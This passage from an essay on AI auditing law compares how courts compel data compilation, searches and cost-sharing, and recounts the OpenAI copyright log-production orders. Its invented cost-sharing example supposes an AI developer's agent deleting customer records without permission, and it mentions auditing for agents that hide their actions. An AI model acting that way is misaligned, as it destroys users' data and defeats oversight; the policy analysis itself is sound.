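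De-identification is also easier to require under British law. In a 2008 Scottish case that the ICO cites, the House of Lords considered a method of altering statistics slightly to prevent anyone from identifying the people behind them. Lord Hope called this a "disguise, or camouflage" for information the agency already held, and found that it created nothing new. In *Yeager*, the D.C. Circuit had refused to require a somewhat similar blurring of dates and places. The UK act also requires an authority to write a new summary if the requester asks for one at the outset and providing it is reasonably practicable.

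### Hours and costs

Sweden comes closest to measuring the duty in hours of work. Its Freedom of the Press Act treats a compilation of stored data as held by an authority only if the authority can make it available by "routine measures" (*rutinbetonade åtgärder*). In the bill that proposed this wording, the government explained it as a limited amount of work without significant cost.

A man asked Sweden's tax agency for the identity numbers of everyone who emigrated from Sweden to Estonia, Latvia or Lithuania between 2009 and 2013. The agency estimated four to six hours of programming and quality checks. In *HFD 2015 ref 25* (2015), the Supreme Administrative Court (Högsta förvaltningsdomstolen) held that this was too much work to count as routine, although the man pointed out that a lower court had once accepted five or six hours.

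Under the ruling, an authority may have to make a list that it would never need for its own work, and even write a new program if that is simple and cheap. But a requester has no right to have the authority process its data using a program or computing power that the requester provides. If an AI audit law copied this rule, an auditor could not overcome a developer's objection about effort by offering to write the script.

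A request can fail the Swedish test even when it would take little work to answer. In Högsta förvaltningsdomstolen's *Mål nr 620-25* (2025), someone had asked an appeal court for the ages of five of its employees. The appeal court had their dates of birth, so the subtraction would have taken about a minute. The judges ruled that the appeal court did not hold the list, because working out the ages would involve calculations that create new data. A British authority would probably have had to provide it, because the tribunal in Johnson's case did not regard simple arithmetic as creating information. For Request B, the Swedish ruling suggests that a list of flagged sessions would be safer than a total. The total may be treated as new data, although the judges did not discuss counting.

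In the UK, the ICO says that an authority either holds information or doesn't, however long it would take to compile. If the authority does hold it, section 12 of the act allows it to refuse a request that would cost too much. Regulations made in 2004 set the limit at £600 for central government and £450 for other public authorities, with staff time priced at £25 an hour. That allows 24 hours of work for a ministry and 18 for a council or a hospital. The Swedish emigration list would have fallen well within either limit, but Rankin's data and the Australian registers would have exceeded both.

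### A test that already binds companies

All of these rules apply to public bodies, but the EU's Data Act, *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2023), applies a test of effort to private companies. It gives users of connected products, such as cars and household appliances that send data to their makers, access to the data those products generate. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Readily available data* reproduces the key definition, which covers data that a company "lawfully obtains or can lawfully obtain" from the product or a related service, "without disproportionate effort going beyond a simple operation".

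The definition can be read in two ways. Any effort beyond a simple operation might count as disproportionate, which would let a company refuse even a modest join of two tables. Or a company might be able to refuse only if the effort is both more than a simple operation and disproportionate. The Council of the European Union's summary of the political agreement on the act slightly favours the second reading, because it describes readily available data as data that holders can share without disproportionate effort and does not mention a simple operation. On that reading, a court would also have to decide what to weigh the effort against, presumably the value of the data. The tests for whether a public body's document exists do not involve that comparison.

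The Court's language in *Typke* resembles language used in drafting the act. In a note on the negotiations, the Council of the European Union (2023) preferred the word "pre-processed" for data that companies have not substantially modified and that "do not require substantial investment".

The phrase "can lawfully obtain" may matter more to auditors than the limit on effort. It covers data that the company does not yet have but could easily get, whereas FOIA and the UK act cover only what the holder already has. An AI audit law with similar wording might cover a log that the developer's system could record but currently doesn't. The Data Act is of little direct use to an auditor, because it serves the users of connected products and would not ordinarily cover a chatbot's logs. It may also change, since the European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025. Osborne Clarke's *Changes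 made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission* (2025) marks them up against the original text.

The table compares the six tests.

| Legal system | What the test measures | Whose normal practice sets the standard | Separate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, public documents | Tools, with "substantial investment" as the reason for the line | Ordinary users of the institution's database | None stated in *Typke* |
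| EU Data Act | Effort beyond a simple operation | Nobody's in particular | None in the definition |
| United Kingdom | Skill and judgment | Anyone with similar skills | Cost, equal to 18 or 24 hours |
| Ontario | Expertise and software | The institution's own staff | Unreasonable interference with operations |
| Australia | Equipment, including software | The agency's own operations | Substantial and unreasonable diversion of resources |
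| Sweden | Hours and cost, with no new data | The authority's own competence and the general state of technology | Legal power to compile personal data |

None of these legal tests would entitle an auditor to Request D, the repeat of a dangerous-capability test on an earlier checkpoint. However much compiling they require, they cover only information that someone has stored or that a product generates in use.

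### Poor tools and capable ones

Four of the six tests depend at least partly on the holder's own resources or habits, so a holder can reduce its duty by staying badly equipped. For example, two developers might have identical logs, but one has built a search page for its safety staff while the other keeps raw text that nobody can search without writing code. Under *Typke*, the first would owe an auditor far more than the second, which seems backwards if the audit is meant to check whether a developer is monitoring its models properly.

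Typke made a version of this objection, saying that institutions might hide documents by splitting them into parts that no preprogrammed query could find. The Court replied that someone could also destroy a paper document. This answer is weak because destroying a file to defeat a request is a distinct act that a legislature can punish, and in the UK it is a crime. Failing to build a search tool looks like ordinary budgeting, and it would be very hard to prove that anyone did it to avoid auditors. In its commentary *Judgment on access to information contained in electronic databases*, the environmental law group ClientEarth took the ruling as a sign that the EU's transparency rules were becoming obsolete.

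The Australian company warned that agencies could choose storage methods that put information out of reach. The judges conceded that their reading might seem anomalous because it could excuse an agency from work that would not have overburdened it, but they thought the company's reading produced worse anomalies.

Only the Ontario court treated avoidance as a reason to rule for the requester. Moldaver objected that the lower court's approach would make access depend on whether the police already used the right program, however little work it would take to write one. He quoted a British Columbia commissioner who had said that public bodies must design their systems so that they can provide access, though the commissioner had decided that the ministry in that case need not produce the information. Slaw's *Electronic Records and Freedom of Information* (2009), a legal magazine's commentary on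 the ruling, noted that the result depended partly on wording that other statutes generally lack. A reader replied that the decision seemed "pretty radical" and asked whether such a request would ever become unreasonable. Ontario's rule on interference with operations limits such requests, but the police would have had to show how two weeks of one analyst's time hindered their work.

Because these tests depend on the holder's resources, they require more from a holder with very good tools. An engineer at an AI developer can describe a count in plain English and have an AI agent write and run the query. If staff ordinarily query databases this way, the agent is arguably one of the "search tools currently available", and *Typke* would then exclude very few queries. In Australia, a developer whose agents write new programs every day would struggle to argue that writing another is extraordinary.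 Under the 2015 ruling in Sweden, courts may consider general technical progress and the authority's own technical competence. Four hours of programming in 2014 might take an agent a few minutes today, although someone would still have to check the list.

Faster AI tools would help a requester where a test depends on the tools or hours needed, but much less where it excludes new facts or contestable judgments, as in the Swedish ruling on ages and the British hospital example. Large jobs would remain expensive even with AI. No Swedish court would call the reading of METR's transcripts a routine measure, even though AI agents did most of it.

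On September 3, 2026, Sweden's government ordered an inquiry into how authorities' use of AI fits with the Swedish principle of public access. The terms of reference, set out in Regeringen's *En analys av tillämpningen av offentlighetsprincipen vid myndigheters användning av artificiell intelligens* (2026), acknowledge that there are no guiding rulings on the subject. They ask the inquiry to consider, among other things, whether material that did not previously count as a public document might now count as one because of the new technology. The inquiry must report by November 15, 2027.

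Data-protection law may limit the effect in the meantime. IMY, Sweden's data-protection authority, examined a proposed AI service to help municipalities release public documents. It concluded that, on balance, the complete service's use of personal data should not be regarded as necessary and proportionate for now, especially where the data are sensitive. Naturvårdsverket's *Rätt till insyn* (2026), a set of slides on what appears to be the same project, warns that automation can hide too much or too little. Under Swedish law, an authority holds a compilation of personal data only if it has the legal power to make it, so a tool it may not lawfully use should not enlarge its duty to release documents. An AI developer could try the same argument against an auditor who wanted it to run a model over users' conversations. The argument would be less convincing if the developer already ran automated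 monitors over those conversations for its own purposes.

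## How hard the holder must look and who pays

The law limits how hard a holder must look for information, even when the information plainly exists. FOIA requires an agency to make a reasonable search before it may say it has nothing more. In civil lawsuits, judges apply proportionality, weighing the cost and intrusion of a request against the value of what it would yield. A developer that lost the argument over whether a count of flagged sessions already exists could still object that finding the flags would cost too much.

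### What counts as a reasonable search

Harold Weisberg spent more than a decade suing for the FBI's scientific tests on evidence from the Kennedy assassination. The FBI could not find a photographic plate from a test of a lead smear on a Dallas curbstone. In 1980 the D.C. Circuit refused to rule for the FBI because the FBI's sworn statements did not identify the files its agents had searched. Weisberg's lawyer then questioned the agent responsible, who described the rooms and drawers he had checked and the colleagues he had asked.

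Judge McGowan (1983), writing for the D.C. Circuit in *Weisberg v. Department of Justice*, held that the FBI had searched adequately even though it never found a missing plate. An agency must show that its search was "reasonably calculated to uncover all relevant documents", but it doesn't have to prove that nothing else exists.

Weisberg also wanted the FBI to run new tests if it could not find the old results. McGowan refused because there was no evidence that the FBI had ever run one of the tests, and repeating the other would not have produced the missing report. He noted that Weisberg had raised no suspicion that the FBI had disposed of results in circumstances that would justify such "extraordinary relief". This leaves a small chance that a court would grant Request D, the repeat of a dangerous-capability test, if a developer destroyed the original results to keep them from an auditor.

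An agency must also choose sensible places to look. Carl Oglesby asked six agencies for records about Reinhard Gehlen, a German general who worked with American intelligence after the Second World War. The State Department searched only its central foreign-policy files, which it considered the "most likely" place to find them. In *Carl Oglesby v. the United States Department of the Army* (1990), the D.C. Circuit said that an agency need not search every system, but cannot stop at one if others are likely to hold the information. The agency must also describe its search terms and methods in reasonable detail, and swear that it searched all the files likely to contain relevant material.

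A similar rule would help AI auditors. A developer's monitoring flags might be recorded in a database, in incident reports and in engineers' messages. A developer that searched only the database would have to explain why the other places were unlikely to contain more flags.

The D.C. Circuit required less work from the National Archives than from the State Department. The Archives told Oglesby that its records on one wartime operation were too numerous to search, but that he could go through all of them in its research room, and the court accepted this. By analogy, a developer might satisfy an auditor's request by letting the auditor search the logs, though the auditor would then do most of the work.

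Disputes over searches of modern systems can depend on obscure features. In *Kitlinski v. Department of Justice* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the department to confirm that its search of a Microsoft email system had covered "journaled emails", which are copies the system files automatically, or else to run a wider search. The recent case *Long v. ICE* concerned data dictionaries, which explain what a database's fields and codes mean. According to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026), a collection of case summaries, the judge allowed ICE to search the repository where it keeps these documents instead of extracting the information from the databases, even if this made the search "imperfect". But the judge accepted the requester's complaint that ICE had omitted plain-English translations of the codes. An auditor would need equivalent documents from a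 developer to write a good query.

### When a search costs too much

FOIA excuses an agency from electronic searches that would "significantly interfere with the operation of the agency's automated information system". The exception covers only interference with the computer system, so a search that kept ten people busy for a month would fall outside it if the system went on working normally. A developer could invoke a similar exception if a query over its live logs would slow the service for users, but the argument would be weak if the developer could run the query on a separate copy of the logs, as companies often do for their own analysis.

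Agencies more often rely on a broader limit, which judges have inferred from the duty to make reasonable efforts. In *Aaronson v. Department of Justice*, decided in February 2026, an investigative journalist wanted records about FBI agents who had posed as members of the press. One request would have required the FBI to search four and a half years of email in more than 70,000 accounts. FOIA Advisor reports that the judge found this unduly burdensome and rejected the journalist's argument that the FBI could search its email systems in bulk with tools it already had.

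The number of records alone does not usually determine whether a holder must search them. The Department of Justice's *Keeping Gov't Beholden, Inc. v. DOJ* (2021) summarizes an earlier case about more than 73,000 FBI email accounts. The judge in that case was "skeptical" that an agency could refuse a request because of volume alone, but said it could refuse if identifying the relevant records would be unreasonably burdensome.

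In March 2026, a judge in the same Washington court rejected the Department of Homeland Security's complaint that it had 300,382 potentially relevant pages to process for the Heritage Foundation. The department had not explained why better search terms could not remove many of the irrelevant pages, and the judge agreed with Heritage that the department could have used an e-discovery tool (software for sorting large collections of documents). The judge ordered the department to review a sample, propose terms to exclude irrelevant pages, negotiate with Heritage and search again. A Texas judge reached a similar result in 2025, after an FBI search for "public integrity" returned about 800,000 hits. According to the Department of Justice's *Rute v. DOJ* (2025), the judge accepted the requester's argument that adding "Collin County" to the search would probably have reduced that number.

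These decisions can be reconciled with *Center for Immigration Studies v. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services*, in which Judge Trevor McFadden excused an agency from producing all the emails of just three officials over about nine months. The center had asked for every email, so no search term could have reduced the number the agency would have had to review and redact. A large number of hits is a much stronger excuse when the requester has asked for everything than when a better search would remove most of them.

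An auditor who asked for all of a developer's agent logs for a year would be in the center's position. Request C, for a sample of transcripts, is safer because the auditor can set the size of the sample and the developer can estimate the cost of producing it.

### The rules for evidence in lawsuits

Anyone who sues a company in federal court can use the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure to get evidence from it. Judges applied these rules when they ordered OpenAI to produce ChatGPT logs. The rules require more of the holder than FOIA does, but they also give judges more freedom to limit a request.

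Rule 34 covers documents and electronically stored information, including "data or data compilations". If necessary, the holder must translate the data into a "reasonably usable form". The committee that added data compilations to the rule in 1970 said that a company might have to use its own equipment to print out data that its opponent could not otherwise read. Copying an email header into a file would be routine under this rule, although in *Hagar* the Fifth Circuit treated it as creating a new record.

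Judges have generally held that Rule 34 does not require a party to write new documents, but they often order parties to run queries on their databases. In *National Lawyers Guild v. City of Hayward*, a California public records case, Justice Kruger (2020) quoted a 2014 ruling that under the federal approach, even a company outside the lawsuit cannot refuse to produce electronic data merely because it would have to write new code to extract them. That approach is much more demanding than *Gelb*, in which a judge excused the Pentagon's finance agency from writing a program to combine several databases.

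Rule 26(b)(1) limits evidence-gathering to what is relevant and "proportional to the needs of the case". Judges consider the importance of the issues, the amount in dispute, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the evidence would help to resolve the case, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. The current version dates from 2015. Its drafters noted that one side often holds nearly all the information, and thought it proper for that side to bear more of the work. AI audits are usually like this, since only the developer has the logs.

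Under Rule 26(b)(2)(B), a party does not at first have to search sources of electronic data that it identifies as "not reasonably accessible because of undue burden or cost". If the other side objects, the party has to prove the burden or cost. Even if it does, a judge can order the search for good cause and set conditions, such as having the requester pay part of the bill.

OpenAI said it could not feasibly reconstruct the times of agents' actions beyond the 20 it retrieved, and METR's investigators had no procedure for contesting this. In a lawsuit, OpenAI would have had to identify where the other times might be recorded and justify its estimate of the work, and a judge could have ordered it to recover a few hundred more.

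### Sharing the cost of a search

In American lawsuits, whoever holds the evidence usually pays to produce it. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), Laura Zubulake, an equities trader suing the bank UBS for sex discrimination and retaliation, wanted emails that survived only on backup tapes. Judge Shira Scheindlin held that a judge should consider shifting costs to the requester only when data are inaccessible, as they are on tapes that someone must restore before searching. She listed seven factors to weigh in that decision, roughly in order of importance.

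The table applies them to an invented case with made-up figures. A small company sues an AI developer for $4 million, alleging that the developer's agent deleted its customer records. The company asks for logs of other sessions in which agents deleted files without permission during the same six months. Restoring the old logs from backup and searching them would cost $240,000, and reviewing the results another $90,000.

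| Factor | Invented facts | Whom it favors |
|---|---|---|
| How closely the request targets relevant information | It covers one behavior over six months, and a 5% sample found 40 relevant sessions | The company |
| Whether the information is available elsewhere | The developer deleted the live logs after 30 days | The company |
| Total cost compared with the amount in dispute | $330,000 against $4 million, or about 8% | The company |
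| Total cost compared with each side's resources | The developer earns $3 billion a year; the company has $2 million in assets | The company |
| Who can control the cost, and who has reason to | The company can narrow its request; the developer chose the backup format | Neither |
| Importance of the issues | Other users face the same risk, but the dispute is mainly about money | Neither |
| Who benefits from the information | Mostly the company | The developer |

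Scheindlin ordered Zubulake to pay a quarter of the cost of restoring and searching the remaining tapes, even though four of the factors weighed against making her pay, two were neutral and only the last favored UBS. Her reason was that it was uncertain how much the tapes would help Zubulake. UBS had estimated the cost of restoring and searching them at about $166,000. It also had to pay for all of the review, at an estimated $108,000. If a judge divided the invented costs in the same way, the company would pay $60,000 and the developer $270,000. If the developer had kept the logs in a searchable database, it would normally pay everything.

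Before deciding who should pay, Scheindlin made UBS restore five tapes Zubulake chose, at UBS's own expense. This cost about $19,000 and yielded some 600 relevant emails. The judge in the Heritage case also ordered a sample, for a somewhat different purpose. Sampling is an obvious way to handle a developer's claim that an audit request would be ruinously expensive, because it replaces a guess about the cost with a measurement.

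Some of her factors would need to change for an audit. An auditor isn't suing for money, so there is no amount in dispute to compare with the cost. The seriousness of the risk under investigation would be a sensible substitute, though it is much harder to measure. The last factor would change too, since the public benefits from an audit more than the auditor does.

### Who pays for redaction

Under FOIA, commercial requesters can be charged for searching, copying and reviewing records, while journalists and academic researchers pay only for copying.

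Under a separate California rule for electronic records, the requester must also pay if the request "would require data compilation, extraction, or programming". The state's Supreme Court interpreted "extraction" in the *Hayward* case.

The National Lawyers Guild asked the city of Hayward for records of how its police handled demonstrations in Berkeley in 2014. The city found about 90 hours of body-camera video, and the guild narrowed its request to six hours. A city employee then spent 35.3 hours using a free video editor to remove medical details and police tactics. The city billed the guild $2,938.58, nearly all for staff time, and argued that cutting material out of a video was extraction.

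Kruger, writing for a unanimous court, disagreed. She held that extraction means retrieving data to produce a record, such as pulling employees' demographic details from a personnel database into a spreadsheet. It does not cover redaction or an ordinary search through an inbox or folder. She pointed out that the statute already had a word for removing exempt material, "deletion", and that the city's reading would let agencies charge for redacting an electronic document but not a paper copy. She also worried that many requesters could not afford such bills.

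Under her rule, the auditor in Request C would pay for pulling the sample out of a large database, and the developer would pay for deleting personal details from the transcripts, which could easily cost more. The developer would therefore have a reason to keep personal details in separate fields that are easy to remove, but the auditor would have little reason to keep the sample small.

California agencies must construct a record if that only requires retrieving data, but they need not generate "new substantive content". Kruger's examples of work they can refuse include performing calculations on data and making inventories. She also described an earlier ruling that the State Bar did not have to de-identify its data on exam applicants by grouping them into new categories or adding random noise. Her approach differs from Wardlaw's in the gun-tracing case, where the Ninth Circuit was willing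 to treat a total as an existing record. In California, as in Sweden, an auditor making Request B would do better to ask for a list than a total.

### Searches for personal data in the UK

The UK has a search standard that already applies to AI developers. Data-protection law lets people ask a company for the personal data it holds about them, usually for free. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, they are entitled only to what the company can provide after a "reasonable and proportionate search". Parliament backdated this rule to January 1, 2024. The rule largely confirmed earlier court decisions, including the Court of Appeal's in *Ittihadieh v 5–11 Cheyne Gardens* (2017).

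The act sets no limit in hours or pounds on the search, whereas requests to British public bodies are subject to a cost limit. Suppose a user asks a chatbot's developer for her own conversations. The developer can find them by her account number, so it would struggle to call the search disproportionate. It could much more easily refuse if she also asked for everything other users have typed about her, because it would have to search millions of strangers' conversations for her name and work out which results concern someone else with the same name.

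An auditor can't use this right to study other people's logs. But the standard could work in an audit law, because it lets a judge consider the intrusion on users as well as the developer's costs.

### Whether AI weakens the burden defense

Many estimates of burden assume that people will read everything. The Department of Justice's *Feds Freedom v. DOD* (2025) describes a case in which the Pentagon estimated that a request would yield more than 2,000 emails, with an average of three pages per email and ten per attachment, for a total of at least 26,000 pages. The National Security Archive's *Clarify or Close* (2026) describes a letter in which the Energy Department treated anything over 5,000 pages as "voluminous". The department had found 92,823 pages and gave the archive three business days to clarify its request.

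An AI model can read that much text in far less time than a person, so holders should find it harder to claim that review is too expensive. In 2015, the drafters of Rule 26 urged judges to consider new ways of reducing the burden as reliable search methods became available. An AI developer's cost estimate would be especially hard to defend if the developer sold a model for reviewing documents but based the estimate on the hourly rate of human reviewers.

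The recent decisions only partly support this argument. The judges in the Heritage and *Rute* cases refused to accept burdens that a better search could have reduced, but the remedies they discussed were mostly ordinary search terms. Neither ruling required an agency to have AI read the documents. In *Aaronson*, the judge would not even require a bulk search with existing software.

American judges have also been reluctant to tell a party which technology to use. In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck refused to make the city use software that learns to identify relevant documents from lawyers' decisions, although he thought it would be cheaper and better than keyword searches. He added that it might one day be unreasonable to refuse such software. A holder's freedom to choose its method is easier to defend when it pays the extra cost of a slow method than when it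 uses that cost as a reason to produce nothing.

AI review also costs money. METR's investigation alone used about $400,000 of model credits. Cheaper review may also lead auditors to ask for more. Some costs come from work other than reading, such as restoring old backups or protecting users' privacy while a model goes through their conversations.

Checking the model's redactions is another expense. If a model misses a name in a FOIA release, anyone may see it, so an agency has good reason to have people check every page. An auditor bound by a duty of confidentiality can report such a mistake and delete the name. A developer could therefore accept a higher error rate for an audit than an agency could for a public release, at least where the missed details are not especially sensitive.

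AI also makes it harder to divide the cost. Hayward's lawyer had suggested that redaction should count as extraction only when it takes special effort with the technology of the time, so a requester might pay for video editing today but not in ten years. Kruger doubted that legislators had meant judges to assess this case by case. In a separate opinion, Justice Cuéllar imagined an AI system that finds and retrieves the relevant records and leaves out the exempt parts in a single operation. California's rule would charge the requester for retrieval and the agency for redaction, but such a system would combine the two costs. Cuéllar thought agencies might be able to share some of the system's cost with requesters. For AI audits, where one run of a model could select, redact and label a sample of transcripts, legislators would do better to divide the total cost than to argue over which part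 of the run was extraction.

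## What courts have ordered AI developers to produce

The fullest record of what an American court can make an AI developer extract comes from a copyright dispute in New York. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, traces the dispute to two suits filed in 2023 by the Authors Guild and The New York Times. In April 2025 the federal courts combined a dozen similar cases under Judge Sidney Stein. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles disputes over discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial), and the losing party can take its objections to Stein.

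The news organizations say that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces them in its answers. The evidence for the second claim is in OpenAI's logs. OpenAI's main defense is fair use, a doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. That defense relies partly on people's many uses of ChatGPT that are unrelated to news.

### Chats that OpenAI would have deleted

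In January 2025 the news organizations asked Wang to stop OpenAI from deleting logs. She refused to make OpenAI keep every log, but asked whether it could separate or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May she still had no clear answer. In her *Order* of May 13, Wang (2025) directed OpenAI to keep and segregate all the logs it would otherwise have deleted from then on, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

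OpenAI objected that it already kept tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add little. Wang replied a day later with a hypothetical she had raised in January, in which a user found a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, heard about the lawsuit and deleted the evidence. If such users delete more often than others, the remaining chats will understate the copying, however many there are. She left open whether the order was proportional, but Stein upheld it in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were using the model to infringe copyright.

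In October 2025 Wang ended OpenAI's duty to save new chats, effective September 26, but OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside. OpenAI told Wang in May 2025 that it was taking what steps it could to comply, but in a July 2026 motion for sanctions the news plaintiffs (2026) accused it of taking none.

FOIA imposes no comparable duty to preserve records. A court can order a litigant to preserve them, but only once a lawsuit is under way or expected, so an auditor who is not suing could not get such an order.

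### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

In May 2024, the news organizations first asked for logs related to their own content. OpenAI (2025) explained in a brief to Stein that it could not search for these directly because it compresses conversations before putting them in long-term storage, after which only a few details, such as the date, remain searchable. It would have to decompress billions of conversations to find every one that mentions The New York Times. The two sides therefore agreed to work from a sample.

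The news organizations and OpenAI disagreed about the size of the sample. The news organizations proposed in May 2025 that it include more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered up to 20 million. In July the news organizations asked Magistrate Judge Wang to order 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024. They eventually accepted 20 million, at most about 0.2% of the tens of billions of conversations in total, but reserved the right to ask for more.

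Whether 20 million is enough depends on how rare the relevant chats are. The news organizations and their expert estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations contained relevant material, which would mean 200 to 1,200 conversations in the sample. OpenAI had cited Cochran's formula, a standard way to choose a sample size:

n = z²p(1 − p) / e²

Here n is the sample size, p is the expected share of relevant conversations, e is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p at 0.001% and a random sample of 20 million, the margin of error is about 14% of the estimate. A sample of 120 million would have taken six times as much work and reduced the margin to about 6%, making the estimate less than two and a half times as precise.

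According to Anderson Kill's *AI Weekly Update for the Week of November 2, 2025* (2025), the sample left out temporary chats, deleted chats and Enterprise customers' logs. A larger sample drawn from the same pool would leave them out too. An auditor who accepts a sample should therefore ask what the developer drew it from as well as how big it is.

The news organizations chose the conversations using a list of metadata that OpenAI supplied, and in August 2025 they sent back a list of nearly 20 million. OpenAI then had to retrieve each conversation, decompress it, process it and remove identifying details. Vincent Monaco, the employee who gave OpenAI's sworn statements on the subject, estimated that de-identification would take three to four weeks, with one engineer spending 20% of their time on it. That is only three or four working days of labor, plus a computing cost that is redacted in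 the public filings. The preparation took much longer and was still unfinished in mid-November.

### Who would search the sample

In October 2025 the news organizations asked OpenAI to commit to handing over the whole sample. OpenAI refused, offering instead to search the sample itself and produce only the relevant conversations. The news organizations accused OpenAI of going back on an agreement, while OpenAI said it had only ever offered a sample for the parties to search.

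OpenAI proposed using search terms and n-gram matching, which looks for short runs of words that two texts share, to find chats that reproduced articles. It would describe the remaining chats using classifiers, programs that sort conversations into types, so that nobody outside the company had to read those chats. The parties had already used these methods elsewhere in the case. In May, Wang had told them to use classifiers to study the API logs, which record developers' use of OpenAI's models through their own software.

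This would have been a form of Request C, the labelled sample of transcripts, with OpenAI doing the labelling. OpenAI would have handed over perhaps 1,200 conversations at most, by the news organizations' own estimate, and the rest of the 20 million would have stayed private.

Wang rejected it in a two-page *Order* of November 7 (Wang), which gave OpenAI until November 14, or seven days after it finished de-identifying the chats, to produce all 20 million. She wrote that OpenAI had not explained why de-identification and the existing protective order, which restricts how the parties may use and share evidence, were inadequate safeguards. When she refused to reconsider in December, she explained that the whole sample was relevant because chats that reproduced articles bore on the claims and the rest bore on OpenAI's defense.

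OpenAI thus made the unrelated chats relevant by relying on them. It answered that classifiers could show how people use ChatGPT. They could, but the news organizations would then have had to trust OpenAI's categories and settings on a question that might decide the case. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) similarly argues that if one side controls a search's index and matching logic, the other may be unable to check that the results are complete or to test a different theory.

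That is the best argument for the order, but Wang did not make it in November. OpenAI complained that she had overlooked its proposal, which does not appear in the November order.

### The privacy argument

OpenAI made a serious argument about its users' privacy, although the news plaintiffs (2025) called its concern for them a pretext. De-identification removes names, contact details and identifying numbers, but it was not designed to remove private information that identifies nobody directly, such as medical details, finances or confidential source code. A reader can also combine such details to work out who someone is. OpenAI gave the example of AOL, which published the search queries of 650,000 anonymized users in 2006. Two New York Times reporters identified one of them.

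OpenAI also pointed out that the people in the logs were not parties to the case and could not object. It relied mainly on *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010), in which the Second Circuit faulted a judge for ordering disclosure of thousands of wiretapped conversations without first limiting them to the relevant ones.

Its third argument was about consistency. In September 2025 Wang had refused to make the Times produce logs from its own AI tool, ChatExplorer. *Discoverability of AI Data* (Susskind, 2026) reports that the Times would have had to review more than 80,000 entries. Wang estimated that this would take more than 1,300 hours and that checking for legally privileged material alone would cost over $1 million. At the same pace, about a minute per entry, reviewing 20 million conversations would take about 325,000 hours.

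The two rulings are easier to reconcile than OpenAI suggested. Wang's first reason for not ordering the Times to produce its logs was that they were not relevant to the central issue in the case, because the Times's own use of an AI tool did not bear on fair use. The second was the burden of having lawyers check the logs for material the Times could legally withhold. Nobody proposed that lawyers read all 20 million ChatGPT conversations before OpenAI released them. The result is still uncomfortable, because a reporter's conversation about a confidential source stayed private if it was with ChatExplorer but might not have if it was on an ordinary ChatGPT account.

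Stein affirmed Wang's orders on January 5, 2026. He found that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. He noted that the logs had been reduced from tens of billions to 20 million and de-identified, and that there was a protective order. He distinguished *Rajaratnam*, which concerned secret and possibly illegal wiretaps, because ChatGPT's users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI and nobody questioned its right to keep them.

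That distinction is sound but incomplete, because users who typed something to a chatbot did not agree to let a newspaper's experts read it. Stein was also reviewing Wang's decision for clear error or a mistake of law, so he had to find only that she was entitled to order everything produced, not that this was the best solution.

He also said that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a judge to order the least burdensome discovery possible. OpenAI had cited Rule 26, which tells judges to limit discovery when a party can get the same material from a less burdensome source. But the rule refers to "some other source", and a filtered copy of the same sample hardly counts as another source.

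OpenAI's burden argument was weaker because it had already de-identified all 20 million conversations. Wang asked why it would have done so if it never meant to produce them. OpenAI replied that it always de-identifies conversations before analyzing their content, even when only a program will read them. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI had still already done most of the work. A developer's objection to the burden of an extraction is stronger before the work starts, so an auditor benefits if it has already begun.

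### The sample in *Concord v. Anthropic*

Wang's November order relied partly on *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, a California case in which music publishers are suing the developer of the Claude models. The judge there had directed Anthropic to produce an entire sample of 5 million records.

In a letter a week later, OpenAI (2025) argued that the comparison failed. Each record in *Concord* was one prompt and the model's output, while a ChatGPT conversation can contain many such pairs, so the New York sample was more than four times as large. More importantly, Anthropic had offered to produce the 5 million pairs without filtering them for relevance, so the California judge never had to decide whether a developer could be forced to do so.

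OpenAI was right that *Concord* is weak authority for compelling unfiltered production. The case shows only that a developer can accept such production on negotiated terms. The New York orders are much stronger authority because OpenAI objected at every stage and lost.

The *Concord* order also mentioned the publishers' "need for privacy and effectiveness in reviewing" the sample. A requester needs privacy because its searches reveal what it is looking for and how it plans to prove its case. The news organizations briefly raised a similar objection to agreeing on search terms with OpenAI. An auditor has even more reason to worry, because if it must give the developer a list of phrases that suggest an agent is hiding its actions, the developer learns how to pass the next audit.

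### Nineteen billion redactions

OpenAI produced the sample on December 15, 2025, after an AI tool made more than 19 billion redactions. Wang estimated that this was over a thousand redactions per log and called it "mind boggling". According to the news plaintiffs, she found that the extra layers OpenAI added to its usual tool made the data "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions on January 22, a week before the fact-gathering period ended.

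OpenAI had warned in a November letter that it had designed the original process on the assumption that the parties would narrow the logs first, and that producing everything would require stronger de-identification and about two more weeks. Greater caution was reasonable because outsiders would get every conversation. But the redactions also covered some of the news organizations' own names and web domains, and the news plaintiffs say some of these remained hidden in the second version, hampering their searches.

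An order to de-identify logs is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies what must remain. For Request C, an auditor might need tool names, file paths and the sequence of events, which a program that redacts too much could remove. The auditor could ask to check a few hundred redacted transcripts before the developer processes the rest.

The news plaintiffs also say that OpenAI replaced more than a million of the conversations they had chosen for the sample because it had since deleted them, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They argue that the substitutions left too few chats in which ChatGPT had retrieved articles from the web, which were the chats they most wanted to study. A developer that draws or repairs a sample should have to record every substitution and the reason for it.

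### The 88 million logs

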